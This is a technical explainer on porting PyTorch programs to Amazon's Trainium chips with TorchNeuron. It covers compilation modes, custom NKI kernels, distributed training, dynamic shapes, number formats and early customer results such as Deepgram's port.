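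A print statement can change a program's numerical results by splitting a fused sequence of operations. Adding one to investigate a small discrepancy may therefore make the discrepancy disappear. This only happens when Adaptive Eager Execution is on, so it makes sense to switch it off before looking for numerical errors.

Adaptive Eager Execution is off by default. A developer turns it on by setting the environment variable `TORCH_NEURONX_ENABLE_CONCATENATION` to 1 before starting the script. Bshara and colleagues highlight the feature's better performance in their announcement, but a developer who follows their example and changes only the device's name won't get it. Eager operators still need compiling, and a newly fused sequence presumably needs its own executable, so when AWS says that eager mode with this feature performs well "without compilation overhead", it can only mean without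 the long compilation of an entire model.

### Compiling the whole model

PyTorch's torch.compile function collects many operators into a graph and compiles them together. For the digit model, this takes two more lines before the loop:

```
torch.compiler.set_default_backend("neuron")
model.compile()
```

Without the first line, PyTorch would send the graph to its own code generator, TorchInductor, which TorchNeuron doesn't use. Even a script that uses `torch.accelerator` throughout needs this line if it compiles its model, so the promise that such scripts run unchanged is strictly true only in eager mode.

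Compilation starts when the loop first calls the model. TorchDynamo, a part of PyTorch, examines Python's bytecode, the simple instructions into which Python translates a script. It extracts the PyTorch operators into a graph: a multiplication, an addition, a ReLU, another multiplication and another addition. It also records the conditions under which the graph is valid, such as the batch size. PyTorch checks these conditions on every later call and recompiles if they no longer hold.

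Next, a component called AOT ("ahead of time") Autograd creates separate graphs for the forward and backward calculations. In eager mode, autograd records each operation as it runs, then goes through the record in reverse. AOT Autograd works out the backward calculation before the chip runs anything, so the compiler can optimise it too. This matters because the backward calculation usually needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. AOT Autograd also determines which results the chip must save during the forward calculation. For example, the backward step for ReLU depends on which of the 512 numbers were negative.

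TorchNeuron then translates both graphs into StableHLO. It can include in the graph any custom kernels the developer has written in NKI, Amazon's kernel language. Finally, neuronx-cc, Amazon's graph compiler, optimises each graph for Trainium and compiles it into one NEFF.

torch.compile produces two NEFFs for the digit model, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, while eager mode creates one for each operator. The loss function and the optimiser's update aren't part of the model, so they still run in eager mode unless the developer compiles them too. For some programs, AWS recommends mixing the two modes like this and using torch.compile only for the parts that take the most time.

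### What does a whole graph make possible?

Besides fusing operators, a compiler that receives a whole graph can replace an inefficient method with a better one. Language models start by looking up each word, or piece of a word, in a table of numbers. To fetch row 3 of the table, some programs create a list of zeros with a single 1 in position 3 and multiply it by the table. This gives the correct answer, but nearly all of the multiplications are by zero.

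In eager mode, the compiler receives the list and the multiplication separately and has to carry out both. In a graph, it can recognise the pattern and read row 3 directly, which it has done since the August 2026 release. AWS reports that the change often avoids creating a temporary matrix of about 256 MB and makes the executable up to 96% smaller for programs with this pattern.

A graph also helps the compiler plan data movement. The compiler can start fetching the next layer's weights from main memory while the chip is busy with the current layer, and it can keep weights in the chip's fast memory when several multiplications in a row use them. In an AWS example with an 8-bit number format on Trainium3, the chip now loads a set of weights once instead of 128 times.

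These optimisations make compilation slow, sometimes extremely slow. In May 2026 AWS rewrote the phase that allocates the chip's fast memory, cutting that phase from about 26 minutes to 42 seconds on the customer model it had delayed most. That case was unusual, since the same change shortened total compile time by an average of only 1.4% in Amazon's own tests. The October release made a bigger difference to models that combine different kinds of layers. Amazon found that compile time for the backward graph of one large model fell more than 20-fold.

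Compilation saves time overall only if the program runs long enough. Suppose it takes 20 minutes and then saves a tenth of a second on each batch. The program makes up the 20 minutes after 12,000 batches, which is a small part of a long training run. A researcher who wants to try an idea on 500 batches would finish sooner in eager mode.

Developers can also compile without a Trainium chip by using TorchNeuron's compile-only mode and naming the type of machine that will run the program. A team could compile on an ordinary server, store the executables in a shared cache, and start paying for Trainium only when the executables are ready.

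TorchDynamo splits the graph wherever it meets Python code it cannot capture. According to PyTorch's documentation, larger graphs bring diminishing returns because most optimisations fuse operators that are close together, but AWS tells developers to aim for a single full graph. The advice may differ because PyTorch's compiler mainly produces kernels for groups of neighbouring operators, whereas neuronx-cc also plans memory use across an entire executable. A model that compiles well for a GPU in several pieces may therefore need some rewriting to run at its best on Trainium.

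### Why does it matter that TorchNeuron bypasses TorchInductor?

On GPUs, TorchInductor turns captured graphs into kernels written in Triton, an open-source language similar to Python. TorchNeuron also uses TorchDynamo and AOT Autograd, but it sends the graphs to neuronx-cc instead of TorchInductor.

This makes technical sense because Triton programs divide a calculation into many small blocks, which suits a GPU's many small cores better than Trainium's few large ones. Amazon's compiler can also plan the work of all the engines in a Trainium core together, and Amazon doesn't have to adapt its software whenever TorchInductor's internal design changes.

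However, Amazon's customers don't benefit from other people's work on TorchInductor. If someone at Meta or Nvidia finds a better way for it to fuse operators, Trainium users have to wait for Amazon to build something similar. Settings that developers have tuned for TorchInductor won't help with neuronx-cc either. Improvements to graph capture do carry over, because TorchNeuron also uses TorchDynamo.

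If a compiled model runs slowly on a GPU, an engineer can read the Triton code that TorchInductor generated. On Trainium, the engineer can inspect the StableHLO description, but neuronx-cc, the compiler that processes it next, is closed source.

### Spreading the work over many cores

Large models need many Trainium cores at once. According to AWS, the trn2.48xlarge machine it rents out has 128 physical cores, which the software groups by default into 64 pairs called logical NeuronCores. To use them all, a developer starts the script with torchrun, PyTorch's standard launcher, which runs 64 copies of the script, each controlling one logical core.

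The copies have to join a group before they can exchange data. An example in AWS's *Capture profiles with Neuron Explorer* does this with `dist.init_process_group(backend="neuron")`. Scripts for Nvidia's GPUs often set the backend to "nccl", Nvidia's communication library, so developers may need to change this word too.

After that, the script can use PyTorch's own functions to divide the work among the cores. With distributed data parallel, the simplest method, every core holds a copy of the whole model and processes different images.

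A larger model won't fit on one core. Training with the AdamW optimiser commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight, its correction and the optimiser's records. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 GB, but a logical core on Trainium2 has about 24 GB of memory. Fully sharded data parallel (FSDP) divides the 128 GB among the 64 cores, so each permanently stores 2 GB and temporarily fetches other weights as it needs them. AWS says that developers can use FSDP on Trainium without changing its configuration.

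Tensor parallelism splits a single operator between cores. In the digit model, two cores could each take half of the first layer's 512 columns of weights and produce a 64-by-256 matrix. Together, the two matrices would form the full result. PyTorch handles this with DTensor, a kind of tensor that records how the cores share it. The developer must specify how many cores share each tensor. The best number may differ between Trainium and a GPU because it depends on each core's memory and the speed of the connections between cores.

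Pipeline parallelism gives each group of cores a different set of layers, rather like stations on an assembly line. PyTorch cuts every batch into smaller pieces and passes them along the line. The later stations have nothing to do until the first piece reaches them, and the earlier ones run out of work at the end. If there are p stations and m pieces that all take equally long, each station is idle for this fraction of the time:

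(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 4 stations and 12 pieces, each station is idle for 3/15 of the time, or 20%. TorchNeuron works with PyTorch's standard schedules for the pieces, but AWS says developers must set up Amazon's fast network interface to use this method, even if all the stations are in one machine.

The example from AWS creates a second queue, or stream, for communication, so that a core can multiply two matrices while it adds up data with the other cores. GPU programs use the same technique. But the stream in this example comes from Amazon's `torch_neuronx` package, so a developer who manages streams by hand may have to write separate code for each type of chip.

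TorchNeuron's support is more limited for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. It supports the PyTorch operators that sort words among the different sets of weights, but AWS lists only the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models as supported. AWS directs developers who want to train these models to its own version of the training package TorchTitan. The standard functions alone are therefore not yet enough for many of the strongest open models, which have this design.

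Developers who only want to run an existing model can check a public table before renting hardware. The table, in *Does Your Model Run on AWS Trainium?* (Corvoysier, 2026), covers a selection of popular models from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which now runs its own model code on Trainium through TorchNeuron. It records whether each model worked without changes, how many cores it needed, how much memory it used, and how long the run took, including compilation. Corvoysier also provides a script for repeating the test.

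### Serving models to users

Developers can use the same compiler to deploy a trained model. Companies rarely write their own software for serving a language model, because it has to handle many conversations efficiently. Most use a package such as vLLM. Amazon supplies a plug-in that connects vLLM to Trainium, and another for vLLM Omni, which extends vLLM to other data such as images and sound.

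vLLM finds the plug-in in much the same way as PyTorch finds TorchNeuron, through an entry in the package's installation data. When the server starts, the plug-in calls torch.compile and spreads the model over the available cores. It also lets a new request take the place of a finished one straight away, while other users' answers are still in progress. Programs written for OpenAI's interface can send it requests without learning that the model runs on Trainium.

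User requests vary in length, but the compiler fixes matrix sizes in advance. Servers can round lengths up to a few standard sizes, so a request of 900 words might use an executable built for 1,024. Biran argues that the plug-in's scheduler should handle the rounding, not the model's code, so that the same model definition can serve every kind of chip. He also wants chip makers to extend vLLM through plug-ins instead of maintaining altered copies of it.

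Plug-ins save work for people who write models, but AWS has to keep updating its plug-in as vLLM changes. In August 2026 AWS moved the plug-in from vLLM 0.21 to 0.24 and told users to upgrade. A company that wants a feature from the newest version of vLLM may have to wait until AWS supports it. The company can instead build its own server on TorchNeuron, but it would then have to write the scheduling and memory management that vLLM provides.

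### Finding out why a program is slow

Developers can measure a program's performance on Trainium with `torch.profiler`, PyTorch's built-in profiler. A profiling script lists the activities to record, which for Trainium are "CPU" and "PrivateUse1", the internal name of the device key. The script also needs a settings object called NeuronConfig from Amazon's package. An existing profiling script therefore needs a few new lines but keeps its basic structure.

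AWS advises running the model at least three times before recording a profile. Otherwise the profile may consist largely of compilation and other start-up work. The script must also wait for the chip to finish before it saves the profile, or the last operations may be missing. Recording individual instructions takes up about 5 GB of a Trainium2 chip's memory, so a model that only just fits may fail during this recording.

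Amazon's viewer, Neuron Explorer, shows the recorded Python calls, the PyTorch operators they led to, and what the chip was doing at the time. An engineer can trace a slow step on the chip back to the line of Python that caused it. This is harder in eager mode, where a profile may contain many NEFFs and the engineer first has to find out which one was running. Neuron Explorer has a view of the chain of events to help with this.

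Neuron Explorer combines the functions of Nsight Systems and Nsight Compute. Engineers used to Nvidia's GPUs will recognise the Python and PyTorch part of the recording, but will have to learn what a healthy profile of Trainium's engines and memories looks like.

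## What does not carry over from a CUDA program?

A program that uses only standard PyTorch operators can usually move to Amazon's Trainium chip with a few changed lines. Custom kernels written in CUDA or Triton don't carry over, so someone has to write new ones for Trainium. Other programs contain no custom kernels but still stop, slow down or lose precision because of limits in Amazon's software.

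In the launch post, Bshara and colleagues promised that developers would need to make only a single change, which is a stronger claim than others have made. AWS writes in an overview of its PyTorch packages that PyTorch code can run on Trainium "with minimal modifications", and Cheng used similar words in reporting the launch. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026), an analysis for technology executives, lists CUDA-specific kernels and compatibility gaps in the beta among the remaining obstacles. The compatibility gaps can affect anyone, including the majority of teams, which have no kernels of their own.

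### Finding the code that depends on Nvidia

Developers can roughly estimate the work by searching the source files. Files ending in `.cu` contain CUDA kernels, and files with the line `import triton` usually contain Triton kernels. Calls that begin with `torch.cuda` are the easiest to fix. For example, developers can replace `torch.cuda.synchronize()` with `torch.accelerator.synchronize()`, which does the same job on both chips.

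Packages are harder to judge because the CUDA code is hidden inside them. For example, transformers use attention to relate the words of a text to one another. If a program calls PyTorch's own attention function, `scaled_dot_product_attention`, that line can stay as it is. If it calls the FlashAttention package directly, the developer only has to replace the call with PyTorch's function and swap two dimensions of the input.

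Researchers who have written a CUDA kernel for a new variant of attention have much more to do. They may be able to avoid writing a new kernel by using FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that lets developers describe many variants in a few lines of Python and leaves the rest to the compiler. AWS calls FlexAttention a good candidate for torch.compile on Trainium. If FlexAttention can't express their variant, or the result is too slow, they have to write a kernel in NKI, Amazon's kernel language.

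### What does an NKI kernel look like?

An NKI kernel is a Python function. A kernel that adds two matrices of 128 rows and 512 columns looks roughly like this:

```
@nki.jit
def add(a, b):
    out = nl.ndarray(a.shape, dtype=a.dtype, buffer=nl.shared_hbm)
    a_tile = nl.load(a)
    b_tile = nl.load(b)
    nl.store(out, nl.add(a_tile, b_tile))
    return out
```

In PyTorch, adding two matrices is `a + b`. The kernel also has to reserve space for the result in the chip's main memory, copy both matrices into fast memory, and copy the sum back. Matrices larger than one tile need several. The example in AWS's *NKI Kernel as a Framework Custom Operator* adds matrices of 256 rows and 1,024 columns, so it runs the kernel on four tiles of 128 by 512.

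The functions that begin with `nl` belong to the higher of NKI's two levels, which AWS says will be familiar to people who know Triton or NumPy, Python's standard package for arrays. The lower level, `nki.isa`, gives direct access to the chip's instructions. AWS says kernels skip the first three of the compiler's four stages. This gives developers control over individual instructions, but the compiler does less to improve a poorly planned kernel. AWS therefore urges developers to study the chip's design before they try to make a kernel fast.

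### Moving an attention kernel to Trainium

Attention gives each word a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of d numbers. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text in the matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ is a table with a score for every pair of words. Softmax turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the result for that word is the weighted average of all the values. For a text of 4,096 words, the table has about 16.8 million scores and takes up 34 MB in a 16-bit format. A large model calculates dozens of these tables in every layer.

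FlashAttention saves time by never writing the whole table to main memory. It works through the keys in blocks and keeps three running results for each query: the highest score so far (m), a sum of exponentials (l) and a weighted sum of the values (o). When a block with scores sᵢ and values vᵢ arrives, the kernel updates them:

m′ = max(m, s₁, s₂, …)

l′ = e^(m − m′) l + Σ e^(sᵢ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(sᵢ − m′) vᵢ

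The factor e^(m − m′) corrects the earlier sums whenever a higher score appears. After the last block, o divided by l gives the same answer as the full table, apart from rounding.

These formulas work equally well on Trainium, but the developer has to rewrite the code that divides up the work and moves the data, which is most of the kernel. An Nvidia H100 has 132 small cores, each with about a quarter of a megabyte of fast memory. A CUDA kernel gives each core a block of queries and starts many groups of threads on each core, so that some can calculate while others wait for data.

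A Trainium core has tens of megabytes of fast memory, which AWS calls SBUF, but only one engine for matrix multiplication. Kernels copy data into SBUF explicitly. The blog post *Compile NEFF Executables from NKI Kernels* (jifengwu2k, 2026) shows the basic pattern with a matrix-multiplication kernel that reads tiles into SBUF, adds up partial products in a second fast memory called PSUM, and writes the finished tile back to main memory.

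An attention kernel can follow this pattern with tiles of 128 queries by 512 keys, so 4,096 words need 32 × 8 = 256 tiles of scores. The matrix engine calculates a tile of scores, and the core's other engines find the highest scores and calculate the exponentials and their sums. The matrix engine then has to multiply the weights by the values, which it does by adding up products across SBUF's 128 parallel strips. This multiplication needs one key in each strip, but the tile has one query in each, so the kernel has to transpose the weights first.

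A fast kernel also keeps all the engines busy, for example by computing the next tile's scores on one engine while another computes the current tile's exponentials. A line-by-line translation of a CUDA kernel would have neither the transposition nor this schedule. The same is true of a Triton kernel, although Triton programmers will find more of NKI familiar.

Developers don't have to write this kernel from scratch, because the NKI Library, Amazon's open collection of ready-made kernels, includes Flash Attention 2 and many other versions of attention. AWS's *NKI Samples* explains that AWS already uses such kernels in its own software, so a developer who swaps a standard operator for one of them probably won't gain any speed. They are more useful as a starting point for a new variant.

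Even a ready-made kernel may need different inputs than its CUDA counterpart. Programs often mark the padding at the end of a short text with a mask, a table with an entry for each pair of words. Yotta Labs, which has adapted image and video generators to Trainium, describes an attention kernel from Amazon's library that instead takes limits on which keys are valid for each query. This avoids a large table, but the developer has to calculate the limits and pass them to the kernel.

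### Why does training need another kernel?

A kernel marked with `@nki.jit` already runs on PyTorch tensors. To use it as a PyTorch operator, the developer registers it with the `nki_op` function, much as they would register a Triton kernel. torch.compile can then include it in a larger graph instead of splitting the graph around it. According to AWS, the graph in Amazon's older XLA-based software contained a placeholder, which the compiler replaced with the kernel while it optimised everything else. TorchNeuron likewise passes kernels to the compiler as custom operators.

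That is enough to run a finished model. During training, PyTorch also has to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each input would affect the loss. It has a built-in gradient formula for each standard operator but can't derive one from a custom kernel. If a kernel calculates x², the developer must supply a backward function that multiplies the incoming gradient by 2x, and connect the two with `register_autograd()`.

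The backward version of attention is a bigger job than the forward one. Let P be the matrix of weights after softmax and dO the correction that arrives from the next step. The kernel has to calculate

dV = Pᵀ dO

dP = dO Vᵀ

dS = P ∘ (dP − r)

dQ = dS K / √d

dK = dSᵀ Q / √d

where ∘ multiplies matching entries and r contains the sum of each row of P ∘ dP. This takes four matrix multiplications, plus a fifth to recalculate the scores that FlashAttention didn't store. The forward version needs only two. Amazon's library has backward versions of some kernels, including a form of attention that spreads long texts over several cores, so a team that trains models should check for both directions before it relies on a library kernel.

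A correct backward kernel may also fail PyTorch's usual test, `gradcheck`, on Trainium unless the developer loosens the test. `gradcheck` changes each input very slightly and compares the resulting change in the output with the gradient the kernel computes. These changes are so small that the test is designed for 64-bit numbers, which TorchNeuron runs at 32-bit precision. It is safer to compare the kernel's gradients with those from the standard formula, computed on a CPU.

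### When an operator is missing

In eager mode, TorchNeuron runs unsupported operators on the CPU and issues a warning. AWS says that torch.compile fails by default if the backend can't translate an operator. A model can therefore pass a test in eager mode and fail later, when the team compiles it for production. The team then has to replace the unsupported operator with a combination of other operators, write a kernel for it, or leave it out of the compiled part.

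Running a missing operator on the CPU can be worse than having the program fail. Suppose each of a model's 32 layers has one missing operator that works on a 34 MB matrix, and the link between the chip and the CPU carries 30 GB a second. Copying the matrix there and back takes about 2.2 milliseconds, or 72 milliseconds for all the layers, even if the CPU does its part instantly. A training step that would otherwise take 200 milliseconds now takes 272, so a 30-day run lasts almost 41 days, and the team pays for 11 extra days on a large number of chips. The results are correct, and the only sign of trouble may be a warning among thousands of lines of output.

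The CPU fallback is still useful when a team first tries a model, because the team can find out which operators are missing in one run instead of stopping at each. Before a long run, though, someone should look for the warnings.

AWS says that TorchNeuron runs many kinds of models, including models for language, images and video. It publishes a compatibility table with the status of each operator and the number formats it accepts. A team needs to compare this table with the operators in its own model, because even 99% coverage could leave out an operator that the model uses in every layer. The table must also match the installed version, since AWS had followed the October release with version 2.33.1 by late November.

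Hugging Face's experience suggests that the gaps matter in practice. Its Transformers library is largely ordinary PyTorch code, yet Corvoysier wrote only that any of its models "may run" on Trainium, and published the lookup table to show which ones do. *Taking Trainium3 to the Track* (Corvoysier, 2026), published a month later, describes a month with a borrowed Trainium3 machine, most of which the team spent testing models and "getting more of them to work". A company with one model is unlikely to need a month, but it may lack Hugging Face's expertise or its partnership with AWS.

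### Graph breaks

torch.compile can also lose speed without any operator being missing. This model contains a decision:

```
h = layer1(x)
if h.mean() > 0:
    h = h * 2
y = layer2(h)
```

PyTorch can't determine whether to include the doubling until the chip has calculated the average, so it compiles the code up to the `if`, evaluates the `if` in Python, and starts a new graph afterwards. PyTorch's *torch.compile Troubleshooting* calls this a graph break and advises developers to avoid it, because the compiler can't optimise across the break. The chip must also send the average to the CPU, which can't queue the rest of the work until it arrives.

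The developer can keep everything in one graph by replacing the `if` statement with `h = torch.where(h.mean() > 0, h * 2, h)`. The chip then calculates both results and picks one, which requires a little extra arithmetic but avoids the wait.

Graph breaks also occur on Nvidia's GPUs, so a program that avoids them there will usually avoid them on Trainium. By default, PyTorch doesn't report graph breaks. A developer can list them by setting the environment variable `TORCH_LOGS` to `graph_breaks`. With the option `fullgraph=True`, which AWS recommends for the best performance, PyTorch stops with an error at the first break instead of continuing more slowly.

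### Why does every new input size need compiling?

Many programs receive inputs of varying sizes, such as texts, but a compiled graph normally works for only one size. FuriosaAI, a South Korean chip maker, explains that the graph records the exact size of each tensor, and the compiler may produce code that relies on it, for instance on a length being a power of two. That code might be wrong for another length.

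On GPUs, torch.compile can also produce code that handles a range of sizes. Amazon's compiler can't, because it plans in advance where each tile goes in the chip's fast memory and needs every size to do so. AWS's *NCC_EMOD025*, a page about the resulting error message, tells developers to set `dynamic=False` so that PyTorch compiles separately for each size. PyTorchKR describes this setting as mandatory.

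The launch post's example omits `dynamic=False`. By default, PyTorch treats the first input size as fixed and tries to generate more general code when a later input has a different size. In the digit-recognition example, the error might not appear until the final batch, which has only 32 images. With `dynamic=False`, the program would pause at that batch and compile again. A developer who doesn't mind losing 32 images can avoid both the error and the recompilation by telling the data loader to drop the last, incomplete batch.

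Language models need a more careful solution because a chatbot that accepts prompts of 1 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) could need 4,096 compilations, one for each prompt length. According to PyTorch, compiling a common model takes seconds to minutes. At five minutes each, they would take about 14 days.

The usual remedy is to pad each prompt with meaningless tokens to a standard length. With six lengths (128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096), compilation takes half an hour. But a prompt of 1,100 tokens must use the version for 2,048, so 46% of the tokens the chip processes are padding. The waste is greater in attention, where the number of scores grows with the square of the length, so 2,048 tokens have about 3.5 times as many scores as 1,100. If all prompt lengths are equally common, a quarter of the processed tokens are padding.

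More standard lengths reduce the waste but take longer to compile. With one at every multiple of 128, the same prompt needs only 1,152 tokens, less than 5% of which are padding, but the 32 versions take 2 hours and 40 minutes to compile. That wait is worthwhile for a company that will serve the model for months, but not for a researcher who wants to test it this afternoon. PyTorch also limits how many versions of a function it compiles before it falls back to eager mode, so a team with many lengths may have to raise the limit.

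Generating an answer causes a similar problem. To avoid repeating work, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. If the cache grows with each new token, every token could trigger a compilation. PyTorchKR reports that Hugging Face and AWS strongly recommend a static cache, which reserves space for the longest permitted text at the start. Short conversations leave some of that memory unused.

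Even minor bookkeeping can trigger compilation on Trainium. SemanticDiff's *Move output_ids and EOS masking to CPU in _static_sample* shows a code change for Hugging Face's Transformers library that moves the list of generated tokens from the chip to the CPU, because small operations on the list caused new compilations on Trainium. In a test on an Nvidia GPU, the output was identical and performance differed by 1.4%, so the library could use the same code for both chips. Most users would never have to know about the change, but developers with their own generation code have to find such operations themselves.

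In a mixture-of-experts model, a router assigns each token to a set of weights called an expert. One expert may receive 90 tokens and another 170, and these numbers change with every batch even if every prompt has the same length. TorchNeuron supports a PyTorch operator that multiplies groups of different sizes, and Amazon's library has special kernels for routing, including one for DeepSeek-V3's router. This helps explain why AWS lists particular models (DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3) as supported, rather than mixture-of-experts models in general. A new model with an unusual router may need new kernels even if it is written entirely in PyTorch.

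### Number formats

A program that asks for 64-bit floating-point numbers (float64) gets 32-bit ones on Trainium. This doesn't affect most AI models, since AWS's baseline for training is a 16-bit format, but the loss of precision can be serious for scientific programs. The Earth is about 150 billion metres from the Sun. At that distance, neighbouring float64 numbers are 0.03 millimetres apart, while 32-bit ones are 16 kilometres apart. A simulation of the planets would run without an error and give useless results. Such calculations should stay on the CPU or on a GPU that supports float64. TorchNeuron does run 64-bit integers at full precision, for the operators that support them.

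The limits on low-precision formats affect more people. Many developers store weights in 8-bit floating-point (FP8) formats to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB in a 16-bit format and 70 GB in FP8. TorchNeuron supports FP8 only on Trainium3, and the same is true of MXFP8, a version in which small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. A team with an FP8 model has to rent the newer chips or convert the model to 16 bits. On Trainium2, where a logical core has about 24 GB of memory, the 140 GB of converted weights alone would need six cores.

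FP8 files also come in different versions. NKI has two FP8 types with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. One reserves some bit patterns for infinity, so its largest value is 240, while the other goes up to 448. A team with a weight of 300 has to rescale its weights before loading them as the type that stops at 240.

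## What have early users measured, and when does a move pay?

A port to Trainium pays if it saves more on chips than it costs in engineers' time. To find out, a team has to check that its program runs on Trainium and still gives correct results, then measure how much work it gets for each dollar. Deepgram, which sells speech recognition, has done all of this with TorchNeuron.

### Deepgram's port

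AWS and Deepgram published their case study of Nova-3, Deepgram's transcription model, on October 19, 2026, the day before TorchNeuron's public launch. Le Fil IA's *Comment Deepgram a optimisé son IA vocale à grande échelle* (2026), a French summary of the study, reports that the two companies spent several months porting Nova-3 to Trainium2 with TorchNeuron. The finished system handled 11% to 70% more audio per dollar than the computing options Deepgram had used before. These figures are for offline work, such as transcribing a call centre's recordings, where nobody is waiting for the result.

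The engineers started from Deepgram's standard PyTorch code and ran it in eager mode to find the operators that fell back to the CPU. They then compiled the model and found no CPU fallback in the compiled version. They compiled Nova-3's encoder, which processes the sound, and its decoder, which produces the text, as separate graphs with fixed input sizes. Fixed sizes are less of a problem offline, because software can sort recordings by length before grouping them.

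To check accuracy, the engineers compared each layer's output with the same layer's output on a CPU. They also measured the word error rate of the whole system:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the length of the correct transcript. If the transcript of a 200-word recording has six wrong words, two missing and two extra, its error rate is 5%. Deepgram required the rate on Trainium to match its existing reference values. Engineers can compare layers to find where an error begins and use the word error rate to judge whether customers would notice it.

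Much of the remaining work was to make the model faster. The engineers replaced several layers with fused kernels from Amazon's public NKI Library. One of these calculates the queries, keys and values for attention together, so the chip can read the input once instead of three times. After each change they profiled the model, then kept, adjusted or replaced the kernel. Because the library is public, another company could repeat much of this work without writing its own kernels.

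They also tried batches of 1 to 128 inputs. Suppose a chip takes 1 millisecond to read a layer's weights and 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one recording, and can do both at once. One recording then takes 1 millisecond, and so do ten, because they share the weights. Beyond ten, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so bigger batches bring no further gain. Large batches also make each recording wait for the others. This delay is harmless when processing old phone calls but not when running a voice assistant, and Le Fil IA points out that the savings don't apply to live speech.

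The final system runs eight copies of Nova-3, presumably one per core, on a trn2.3xlarge, a machine with one eight-core Trainium2 chip. Deepgram's server calls the chip directly through software written in Rust, apparently without going through Python. TorchNeuron was important for the port, but a company that wants the same result in production may therefore need to write more than PyTorch code.

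The gain is hard to judge because the accounts of the study don't name the old hardware. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026) refers only to Deepgram's "previous compute options". These were probably Nvidia GPUs, but a GPU from 2020 would be much easier to beat than a current one. The range from 11% to 70% is also so wide that a company with work like Deepgram's can't tell which end to expect.

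Audio per dollar depends on price as well as speed. A machine that handles 20% less audio per hour but costs half as much delivers 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as much audio per dollar, so Trainium2 may not be faster than the old chips. AWS and Deepgram used the rental prices at the time of their evaluation. If the old supplier cut its price by 10%, a dollar there would buy 11% more audio, and the low end of Deepgram's gain would disappear.

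Deepgram also had help from a specialist AWS engineering team, and AWS had an interest in a good result. A smaller customer might have to do the same work alone.

### Does the program run, and are the results the same?

More than 30 early customers were using TorchNeuron by the time Amazon announced the public release, according to Radar Digital's *Amazon TorchNeuron enables running PyTorch on Trainium chips* (2026). Schultz writes that the early adopters moved to Trainium without rewriting their code. Cartesia, for example, ran its standard inference pipeline (the steps that turn a user's input into the model's answer) with minimal changes. Deepgram kept its original model but replaced several of its layers, so Schultz's description fits its port less well.

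The Lieber Institute wants to use AI to speed up or replace molecular dynamics, which simulates the movement of atoms and takes an enormous amount of computing. With TorchNeuron, the institute's researchers can try out models and remove bottlenecks on Trainium. A group that tries many models and discards most of them may benefit more from getting each one running easily than from running it as fast as possible.

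The accounts from Cartesia and the Lieber Institute are evidence that their programs run, but they include no figures for accuracy, speed or cost. Amazon also had no reason to feature anyone who tried TorchNeuron and gave up.

Amazon's engineers also tested whether results stay the same by running one training script on Trainium and on a "conventional chip", changing only the setting that selects the chip. Schultz reports that the model "learned the same things at the same rate" on both, but doesn't name the model or the other chip. The rate is presumably the improvement per training step, not per hour, so it could be the same even if each step took twice as long on Trainium.

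A team that repeats this test also needs to know how much two runs on the same GPU differ, since training usually starts from random weights. Suppose three GPU runs with different starting weights end with losses of 2.31, 2.33 and 2.34. A Trainium run that ends at 2.32 is within the GPU range, but one that ends at 2.42 may have a fault.

One script running successfully doesn't rule out errors in other models, so Amazon tests every build of TorchNeuron on hundreds of thousands of models. Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026) adds that AI agents drive the evaluation. Chen and Patel's *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (2026) puts the hardware used at up to 80,000 cores, or 10,000 chips with eight cores each.

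Testing on this scale should catch most changes that break a popular model, but it gives less protection to a model with a new design. Many public models are retrained versions of a few well-known ones and use the same operators, so hundreds of thousands of models probably include far fewer different designs.

Chen and Patel's engineering team at SemiAnalysis also spent a couple of weeks using TorchNeuron and Amazon's version of TorchTitan on Trainium3. They called the experience "great" but hit a couple of bugs, and judged the software nowhere near as mature as CUDA's. A team of hardware specialists can tolerate a couple of bugs in a couple of weeks, but that rate could be a serious problem for a company whose engineers can't tell a compiler fault from a fault in their own model.

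### How does Trainium compare with other chips?

Speed comparisons should use the compiled version of a program, which Bshara and colleagues recommend for production. Timing a program in eager mode after changing the device name is not enough to conclude that Trainium is slow.

Number formats can also distort the comparison. TorchNeuron's FP8 support was still in private beta when Amazon announced the public beta, according to EconoTimes. A team that serves an FP8 model on Nvidia's GPUs may therefore have to compare it with a 16-bit version on Trainium. The 16-bit version's weights take up twice as many bytes, and reading weights often accounts for most of the time spent generating an answer.

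The most detailed outside benchmark also comes from SemiAnalysis. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real sessions of AI coding agents on a Trainium3 server running vLLM. Such a server can handle many users at once, which keeps the cost of each answer low, or fewer users at a higher speed, so they compared the chips over a range of response speeds. At every speed, Trainium3 did more work per dollar than any other chip they tested, including Nvidia's previous-generation GB300, except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. Trainium3 did less well on how long users waited for the first word of an answer, where Chen and colleagues saw room for improvement.

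This is good evidence that the chip can compete with Nvidia's on cost. Amazon's engineers, including Diamant, helped validate the experiments, so the software was probably well tuned, and an ordinary customer may not get the same performance. The benchmark also tests the chip, the compiler and vLLM together, so it can't show how much TorchNeuron contributed.

The costs in this benchmark are total costs of ownership, which include buying and running the chips. Customers rent the chips instead, and AWS can pass the saving on to them or keep it as profit. To see whether it would save money, a customer has to repeat the calculation with both chips' rental prices, as Deepgram did.

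Specialised software can greatly speed up work on a chip. Decart, which makes live video effects, cut its processing time from 40 milliseconds to 10 in an early test on Trainium, according to GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026). A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so software that handles one frame at a time will fall behind if it takes 40 milliseconds per frame but keep up if it takes 10. The figures come from Decart and cover only one stage of the work. Amazon agreed in November to buy Decart's software, and GeekRadar gives this result as one reason. Because specialists achieved the result, it doesn't show what a developer can expect from TorchNeuron alone.

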